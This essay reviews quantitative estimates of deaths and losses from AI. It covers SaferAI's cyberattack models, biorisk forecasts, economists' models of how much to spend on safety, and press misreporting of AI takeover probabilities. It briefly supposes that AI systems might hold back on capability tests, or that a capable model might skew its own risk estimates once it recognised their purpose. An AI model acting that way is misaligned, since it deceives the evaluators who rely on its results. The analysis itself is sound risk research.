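SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, aims for more exact numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out its method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

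$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{harm per success}$$

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of the four numbers by half, the expected loss would be about $253 million, roughly five times as much. Because the numbers are multiplied together, modest increases in several of them can produce a large increase in the total, which an expert asked only for the total could easily miss.

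The team combined its lists of attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model. It kept the nine that were plausible, that past incidents showed to be common, and in which it expected AI to make a difference. These range from fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

Next, the team divides the chance of success into steps the attacker must complete. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where AI helps most. But a detailed model leaves out routes that nobody has written down, while an expert who judges the whole attack can allow for them. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same small step, so that their combined answers don't match any attack that could happen.

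The team then estimates the baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. It uses incident reports, case studies and crime statistics, mostly from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. These records are poor because criminals don't publish their failures and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations.

To bring AI into the model, the team measures a system's capability with two sets of computer-security tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. It asks the experts to imagine that a given task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and to estimate each number in the model if attackers had full use of that system. Anyone who later tests a new AI system can look up the corresponding estimated risk without assembling the experts again.

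SaferAI collects these estimates with the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer privately before and after a discussion. The cyber team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. They covered only one of the nine attack models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. That model alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each round, each with a range and a written reason. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, give estimates in the roles of five different security experts.

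The last step is to combine the answers by simulation. For a quantity such as the cost of an attack, the computer fits a curve to each expert's best guess and range. The mean of the curve is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest values the curve allows. If the best guess is $2 million and the curve runs from $1 million to $15 million, the mean is $4 million, twice the best guess. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every number in the model from that expert's curves, and multiplies them. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible losses. Unlike Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's premises, this one keeps each expert's answers together.

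### False estimates planted for a reviewer

One outside specialist reviews each baseline. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer a ransomware model with twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of them and rewritten the reasons to match. The table uses the standard names for the three steps and gives each best guess with its range.

| Step | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
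|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% (40–80%) |
| Privilege escalation | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | A little high |
| Collection | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Would not expect this step to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three, and the team concluded that its process works, at least for cyberattacks. But the test was easy. It used one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. The published log includes his comments on the three planted estimates but not on the nine genuine ones, so readers can't tell whether he objected to those too. He also called two large falsifications only "a little high", which suggests that he would let smaller errors pass. If all twelve probabilities were a tenth too high, their product would be about three times the correct value.

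The original ranges are wide, so the baseline is uncertain even when the reviewer agrees with it. Multiplying the three best guesses gives a 32% chance of completing all three steps, while multiplying the low ends gives 4% and the high ends 77%. The simulation would rarely draw three extreme values together, but these are only three of the twelve steps, and the team itself labelled the source material for each of them weak.

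### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. AI that could solve every task in the two tests raised them further. In some models AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it raised the chance of success or the damage. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the estimates for "current" systems are out of date. The method allows for this by tying each estimate to a level of ability.

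In the other two models, estimated losses were lower with AI, partly because of how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very large losses, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrow, even ones. In the example above, an estimator who saw no change in a typical attack might keep the best guess of $2 million but give a range of $1 million to $3 million. That would cut the mean loss from $4 million to $2 million.

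The nine human experts and the simulated ones both worked on the ransomware model for smaller firms. Their probability estimates differed by about 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some places more than ten times as large. If the other eight models have the same gap, their results are far too low, but no human panel has checked them.

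The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. A few very large losses pulled the average of the human panel's simulated losses above the middle half of the results, so a summary that gave only the middle half would leave out the expected loss.

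Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could see which parts they disagree about.

### From money to deaths

All nine models measure harm in dollars. Murray and colleagues note that cyberattacks can also kill people, especially when they hit critical infrastructure, but they chose a single unit for simplicity.

Dividing the losses by the value of a statistical life would not give an estimate of deaths, because a company can lose $10 million without anyone dying. Estimating deaths would require a new final term, the number of people who die per successful attack, along with a baseline for it and a judgement of how AI changes it.

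That term could easily become the most uncertain part of the model. One of SaferAI's scenarios is an attack that cuts off electricity to about a million customers. If that left 2.5 million people without power, a death rate between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 would mean between 25 and 2,500 deaths. The rate would depend on the weather, the length of the power cut and how well hospitals coped, none of which the present model includes. The team would also have to choose its scenarios again, since the costliest attacks are not necessarily the deadliest.

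The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the spread between an ordinary attack and the worst one. Murray and colleagues warn that this approach probably understates total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it, and they recommend modelling those events separately. Most deaths from pandemics and wars come from a few extreme events.

### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

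The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) comes closer to a death estimate, because the event it forecasts is defined partly by its death toll. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Participants estimated this probability directly rather than estimating every part of a model, but they did so several times, with and without particular AI abilities and safeguards, so their answers separate the baseline risk from the added risk.

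The best-known result concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on this test. Multiplying these probabilities by 100,000 deaths gives minimums of 300 and 1,500 expected deaths.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Minimum expected deaths |
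|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

If AI matched the virologists, it would therefore add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, as long as it added epidemics without making the others less deadly. If the additional epidemics killed 10 million people each, the increase would be 120,000 expected deaths a year. The calculation also treats the two medians as one person's forecasts, and it leaves out epidemics that kill fewer than 100,000 people.

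As with LEAP's rapid-progress scenario, the condition itself may not cause all of the added risk. Forecasters may have taken the test result as a sign of wider abilities.

The safeguards in the last row were controls on AI models and a legal duty for companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. The controls included closed weights, meaning developers keep a model's files private, and protection against users who try to bypass its restrictions. The experts estimated that together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, or at least 850 expected deaths a year. That figure applies to the influenza scenario, so it can't be subtracted from the 1,500 in the row above.

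### Two errors in opposite directions

The experts were badly wrong about timing. Most expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

A later survey did not find the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% that the conditional forecast implied. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, after AI had passed the virology test. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question was broader and also counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were not the same people, but the result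 suggests that the earlier experts overstated how much they, or others like them, would change their minds when AI passed the test.

A randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave forecasters a reason for caution. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025.

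| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

Forecasters had expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant effect. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. The trial had 153 participants, of whom about five succeeded in one group and four in the other, so it can't rule out that the models doubled a novice's chances. It also tested systems that are now more than a year old.

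In the two studies, experts expected AI to do well on a written test later than it did, and expected it to help people in a laboratory more than it did. The first error makes an estimate of deaths too low and the second makes it too high, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. If a model has separate estimates for when AI will gain an ability and how much effect that ability will have, forecasters can at least correct each one as evidence arrives.

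Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the final risk fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of forecasts in the first survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that narrowed considerably after people saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median answer was 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk of an outbreak, since an attacker or a careless amateur would still face other obstacles.

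### No past rate for loss of control

SaferAI's method needs a baseline, but AI systems have never escaped human control on a scale that killed large numbers of people. Without AI, the risk of losing control of AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the absolute numbers themselves, so the model would rest on something like Carlsmith's premises. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline applies differently to loss of control, though they think the rest of their method could be adapted.

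New kinds of misuse raise the same problem. If no amateur has ever attempted a certain attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and someone has to invent the figure for a world with AI. SaferAI tends to avoid such cases because it prefers scenarios with precedents. The team considers this reasonable for forecasts of the next twelve months. It is a more serious limitation for estimates of mass death, because the events that would kill the most people have mostly never happened.

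An absence of past events makes very high rates unlikely, but it takes a long time to rule out lower rates that still matter. Fifty years without an event exclude only annual risks above about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That record is too short to distinguish an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. The baseline in the biorisk study is therefore also mainly a judgement, even though it looks like a historical rate.

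### Missing scenarios and linked parameters

Risk modellers can add a "leak" term to a model to account for routes to harm it does not describe. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity. Its estimates also leave out any scenario beyond the nine it models, and it gives no figure for total cyber risk. If the nine scenarios covered a fifth of that risk, the total would be five times the sum of the models' estimates, but nobody knows what share they cover.

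Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts, several of whom concluded that many current methods in effect give lower bounds. This is only partly true of SaferAI's models, because other simplifications push their results up. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system despite its safeguards, and they leave out most of what defenders would do in response. An estimate that omits some attacks and some defences could be too high or too low.

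The numbers in a model also tend to be correlated. An AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others, and easier attacks will attract more attackers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect these correlations.

If there tend to be more attackers when attacks are more likely to succeed, multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives too low a total, just as multiplying separate averages did for the three invented experts.

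SaferAI reduces this problem in two ways. Experts estimate each step assuming the attack got through the previous one, and they tie every estimate to the same level of AI ability. But the model doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success. It also assumes the test scores reflect the AI systems' full abilities. If testers failed to draw out those abilities, or the systems held back, every estimate that depended on the scores would be too low.

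Adding the missing links requires many more estimates. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 possible links and ten have 45. Experts would have to estimate each link with even less evidence than they have for the parameters. Jackson and colleagues take this as an argument for models with few parts. Workshop participants also doubted that detailed models are worth building on such poor data, since the detail can make a guess look precise. SaferAI favors detail because a model with few parts can't show which step AI makes easier.

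### Two approaches to the same threat

The workshop paper compares SaferAI's approach with one that Krystal Jackson and five co-authors proposed earlier in 2026. Both use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. SaferAI builds a network for each attack and estimates the expected loss. Jackson's group builds one for the wider system, including defences, and estimates the probability that AI-enabled cyber threats cross a threshold at which a government or company should act.

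| | SaferAI's scenarios | Jackson's network |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | The steps of one attack | Interacting causes across a system |
| Main result | Expected annual harm, with a range | Probability of crossing a threshold |
| Defences | Mostly left out | Included as variables |
| Main difficulty | Attacks outside the chosen set | Many probabilities to estimate |

The network handles linked parameters better, but its probability tables can become very large. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. For estimating deaths, SaferAI's output is more useful in principle, because a probability of crossing a threshold doesn't show how far beyond it the harm would go. People from both projects wrote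 the comparison, which doesn't rank one method above the other.

Many workshop participants favoured using several models, as weather forecasters do. If models with different assumptions give similar results, those results deserve more confidence, and if the results differ, the difference shows which assumption matters. Jackson and colleagues add that models can be useful even when their totals differ, provided they rank the safeguards in the same order. A shared ranking is enough to decide which safeguard to fund first, but not to estimate a death toll, because one model could give 1,000 expected deaths and another 100,000 with the same ranking.

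Participants were divided over simulated experts. Human specialists who understand both AI and a field such as virology are rare and expensive, so SaferAI used a language model to simulate them. But using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular, and a more capable system might distort its answers if it recognised their purpose.

No one at the workshop could say how to validate a model of a catastrophe that has not happened. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records. AI risk modellers can vary their inputs to see which ones change the result, but a stable result may still be wrong. They can also test single parts of a model against experiments. For example, Active Site's trial measured how much language models helped novices with laboratory work, which is one of the inputs a model of AI-enabled epidemics would need. SaferAI hopes to do the same for cyberattacks by publishing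 its predictions before similar trials begin.

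## Death estimates in cost-benefit analysis

A government that wants to act on a death estimate has to compare spending money on preventing the deaths with other uses of that money. To do this, it needs estimates of the probability of the disaster, the value of preventing one death, and how much the spending would lower the probability. Surveys, panels and tournaments provide estimates of the probability, and government agencies have a standard figure for the value of preventing a death. Researchers have seldom asked experts how much the spending would lower the probability, although this affects the answer just as much.

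### The price of a small risk

The standard figure for valuing prevented deaths in cost-benefit analysis is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that researchers can find out what people would pay by asking them, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

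In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies a value of $10 million per life to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, removing the risk completely would be worth roughly 5–10% of income each year.

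At a risk of 0.1%, the same multiplication gives $10,000 per person. At 10%, it gives $1 million, which is about 12 years of output per head and more than most people could pay. Analysts estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about risks near 1 in 10,000, and it becomes unreliable for a risk a thousand times larger. Jones therefore built a model in which each further dollar people give up reduces their well-being more than the last.

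### Jones's model and its results

Jones assumes a single danger that arrives after about ten years and either kills everyone or passes. Spending on safety reduces the risk as follows:

$$\text{risk} = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{X}\right]$$

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year of GDP would remove. X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending one year of GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second would lower it to 0.625%. Spending is at its best level when another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

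Jones's 1% figure for the risk is his own judgement. He cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which had medians of 5% and 10%, but chooses a lower range that he calls relatively conservative. The survey gave neither a date nor a death toll, and its respondents presumably allowed for the safety work they expected, whereas δ₀ is the risk without any safety work.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
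|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0% to 2% and varying the other assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 13%.

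The optimal amount to spend is zero if the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, this happens if the risk is 0.1%, if spending can remove at most a tenth of the risk, or if spending a year of GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk.

The large spending percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones starts from. In the baseline, Americans spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, about $134,000 per person, and their risk of death falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000.

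The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 version of the paper. Its equations measure spending as a share of ten years of income but value a life at 180 times one year's consumption, as if the ten years were one. This makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. Using the same units for both changes the answer at all but the lowest risk.

| Risk without spending | Best spending, Jones's equations | Best spending, matched units |
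|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With matched units, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Of the variations in the earlier table, only the one that counts a future generation would still justify any spending, about 5% of GDP a year. At least at a risk of 1%, this undercuts Jones's conclusion that people's own interest in surviving is enough to justify large sums.

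A zero in this model doesn't mean that all safety work is a waste. Jones assumes that spending 1% of a year's GDP, about $280 billion, would remove only about 0.35% of the risk. A well-chosen programme might remove far more of it for far less money, and could then be worth funding even at a risk of 0.1%.

### How much of the risk the money removes

The simple version of the calculation is enough for a single programme. The programme's value to each person is the risk, times the share of the risk that it removes, times $10 million.

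| Risk of death | Programme removes 1% of it | Removes 10% | Removes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |

P(doom) alone can't determine what a programme to reduce the risk is worth, because the value also depends on how much of the risk the programme would remove. A tenfold error in either estimate changes the calculated value tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a programme to remove a hundredth of it should pay no more than someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and expects the programme to remove all of it, since both expect a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

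Jones had to guess how far spending would lower the risk. In a quick estimate early in the paper, he supposes that 1% more spending would lower it by at least 0.01% of its level, which he calls plausible. In the baseline of his full model, the same increase lowers it by 0.275% of its level, 27 times as much. He cites no study or survey for either figure.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the 0.01 when he discussed the paper at the conference where Jones presented it. His slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, mark the number with two question marks. He also challenges Jones's comparison with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. People in the pandemic could see who was dying and what the precautions cost, but it is much less clear what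 spending on AI risk would achieve. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, and puts American spending on preventing it at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

His most damaging point may be that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development. Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and that society can buy safety separately, but most proposed safety measures would also affect how AI develops. If a measure works by slowing AI down, the analysis also has to count the benefits that are delayed or lost, which may include saved lives. An earlier paper by Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered ordinary mortality. An estimate of deaths from AI leaves out the deaths that AI might prevent.

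Lashkari also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that the 2023 survey focused on how much to worry instead of which policies would reduce the risks. His criticism applies to most of the exercises on AI deaths. Carlsmith's reviewers, the tournament's forecasters and the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 all gave a probability of disaster without estimating how a particular policy would change it.

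Two studies are partial exceptions. The biologists and biosecurity experts in the 2025 epidemic study estimated the risk with and without specific safeguards. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues also gave estimates with and without mitigations, and MIT's online chart *AI Priority Risk View* shows both estimates for each risk, joined by a line. But the panel's catastrophes included purely financial ones, and neither study estimated what the measures would cost. An economist would need to ask something like, "How likely is AI to kill more than a million people by 2040, and how likely would it be if the government spent $10 billion on this programme?" The experts' answers to the second part would be guesses too, but readers could see how widely they differed.

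### Counting only people alive today

Some philosophers argue for preventing catastrophes mainly because extinction would prevent future generations from existing. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments can't use this argument, because many voters reject its premise and because giving future people that much weight would justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation for a tiny reduction in risk. They propose using the same cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

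One cost-benefit analysis covers disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is then around 1%, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

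Shulman and Thornley describe a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to lower the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a disaster of this size would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save

$$0.001 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 330\text{ million} \approx 180{,}000$$

The American lives saved in expectation are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest official value. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, and that share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. These figures exclude the lives of people in other countries. With the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider most realistic, including a risk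 reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The strongest objection is that they hardly defend the 0.1-point reduction. They acknowledge that a full defence would not fit in the chapter, and instead ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that could be ours, given what we know. They claim that the package would prevent a disaster this decade in at least one of every thousand of these worlds. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. The whole result depends on the assumed reduction, because once they have assumed it, they make no further use of the 1.85% risk. The calculated benefits would be the same if the risk were 1% or 10%.

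Estimates of how much risk a given sum would remove can differ widely. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would remove about 0.5% of the risk from AI. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to remove at least 5% of the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war, a proportional reduction roughly 11 times as large. They chose their measures one by one, so a better return is plausible, but neither paper gives evidence that would settle which figure is closer to the truth.

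The package also has little to do with AI. Its itemised budget totals about $320 billion, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and nearly all the rest for preventing pandemics. The pandemic spending has independent support from the historical record, while AI has no comparable record. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

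The small AI budget makes the test easier to pass. Under their most cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing one of these disasters. Many people who doubt the claim about the whole package could accept that. But they would still have to believe that the money reduces the danger at all, and it might not if, for example, safety research also helps companies build more powerful systems sooner.

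### The numbers in public argument

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, brought this literature to a wider audience on 21 May 2026 in a University of Tasmania lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), which the Australian Treasury published. He argued that markets and governments spend too little on survival because its benefits go to other countries and to people not yet born. He defined extinction as "no survivors, no recovery, no second act" and then cited Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of such a catastrophe in the coming century.

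Ord's one in six covers existential catastrophe from all causes, and some people could survive such a catastrophe. Leigh explained later in the lecture that AI accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points. A listener who mistook the one in six for the chance of extinction from AI would calculate 1.4 billion expected deaths with today's population, compared with at most 820 million using Ord's AI figure.

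Leigh also cited Jones's conclusions that, without counting future generations, spending 1% of GDP a year could be justified, and more than 8% in the baseline. He did not mention that the best amount to spend was zero in a third of Jones's simulations. He said that nobody can specify these probabilities in the ordinary actuarial sense, and took this as a reason to give more weight to prevention.

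Another Australian comparison, Noetel's (2026) *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, sets AI against flying. It reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death from flying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher according to expert forecasters and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts.

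The multiples fit deaths per year. They follow almost exactly from the 2022 tournament's forecasts of catastrophe and extinction, if every catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of today's population. The multiple of 4,000 doesn't fit the risk per flight, which is in different units. Noetel cites the tournament's range of 2% to 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and even 2% is 600,000 times the risk per flight of 1 in 30 million.

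| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 45 million | 320 million |
| Average per year over 75 years | 610,000 | 4.3 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | about 4,000 | about 28,000 |

By the superforecasters' estimates, an average person's risk of dying because of AI is about 1 in 13,500 a year. That is roughly the risk of dying from taking six flights every day for a year.

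The figure of 150 deaths is somewhat low. InTravel Report's *iata 2025 aviation safety report 51* (2026) reproduces industry figures of 394 on-board deaths in 2025 and an average of 198 a year over five years. Replacing 150 with that average lowers the multiple from 4,000 to about 3,000. For 2025 alone, 256 Business News' *How a single Air India crash skewed 2025 aviation fatality figures* gives one death per 13.9 million passengers, about twice the risk that Noetel uses.

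The timing of the risk matters more. Noetel compares the danger that Australians "currently face" to five Dreamliners crashing every day, or about 600,000 deaths a year. But the superforecasters expected nearly all of the risk to come later. Their forecasts for the years to 2030 imply about 11,000 expected deaths a year, roughly 70 times the figure for aviation. Five crashes a day would also kill people every day, whereas the forecasters thought it most likely that no AI catastrophe would happen. The day after Noetel's article, University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeated the risk per flight and both multiples but left out the Dreamliners, the best clue that the comparison was about deaths per year.

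The same survey found that 80% of Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This is useful evidence of what people would give up for safety, but it isn't evidence that a delay would cut the risk by that much, because the reduction was a premise of the question.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

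The arithmetic is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. If he means 0.1% of the existing risk, the result depends on how large that risk is:

| Risk of extinction | Lives saved by removing 0.1 percentage points | Lives saved by removing 0.1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 million | 82,000 |
| 10% | 8.2 million | 820,000 |

On the first reading, Gowers needs to know only that the risk of extinction is at least 0.1% and how much mathematicians can reduce it. His 0.1% for that reduction is only a supposition, and a demanding one, because 0.1 percentage points is also the minimum reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from their $400 billion package.

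## Whether governments can rely on the estimates

In autumn 2026, people connected with two leading AI companies publicly gave new estimates of the probability of an AI disaster. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the episode to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), then wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. With today's population, that means at least 820 million expected deaths. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation the same month, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also gave estimates.

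Most people learned of these estimates from news reports, several of which got the numbers wrong. Even a correctly reported estimate may be a poor basis for policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that governments should not base decisions on such probabilities at all.

### What the speakers said

| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
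| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September | The same | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November lecture | AI takeover, if developers build as fast as they can | 3 years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, November podcast | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Shlegeris, on X | AI misalignment stops you living normally | 1 year | "Maybe 20%" |

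Only Hubinger's number is a probability of death. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) says that most people could die if humanity lost control of superintelligence, but not how likely that would be. His 2023 estimates implied a 50% chance that most people would die after a takeover. If he still believes that, his 15% estimate for the next three years implies roughly 600 million expected deaths.

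Shlegeris's event is much broader. It includes being "dead or enslaved" and suffering collateral damage from a war or a released biological weapon. Someone whose city lost power in such a war would count even if unhurt.

Christiano's most widely quoted remark had no number. He told an audience in Toronto that for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. If AI caused 20% of deaths, cancer would cause about a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also about 20%. The remark therefore implies a lifetime risk from AI of at least 20%, not that AI will probably kill most people. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) quotes the lecture at length, but its subtitle attributes to him the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us".

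### How the numbers changed in the press

The worst error was attributing Shlegeris's 20% to Christiano. On 12 November Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely...*, quoted Shlegeris's sentence correctly and linked to the post. Four days later Wilkins (2026) misattributed the sentence in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, despite citing Dellinger's article for another quotation. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал repeated the mistake the next day in *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026).

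Wilkins thus presented a remark by the head of a small non-profit as a warning from someone who helps oversee OpenAI's safety. Wilkins also changed the timing of the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so", and wrote that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death within months. Christiano had seen a meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months, but he expected much of the danger to come later.

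A smaller change made Christiano's estimate appear to have risen sharply. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him how likely a takeover was within a year, and Christiano answered that the risk was more like 10% than 1%. This is consistent with the 4% he gave in September, because people who compare 1% with 10% are usually thinking in multiples, and on that scale the halfway point is about 3.2%. But the headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) presented the comparison as an estimate of about 10%, so readers who knew the September figure might conclude that his estimate had more than doubled.

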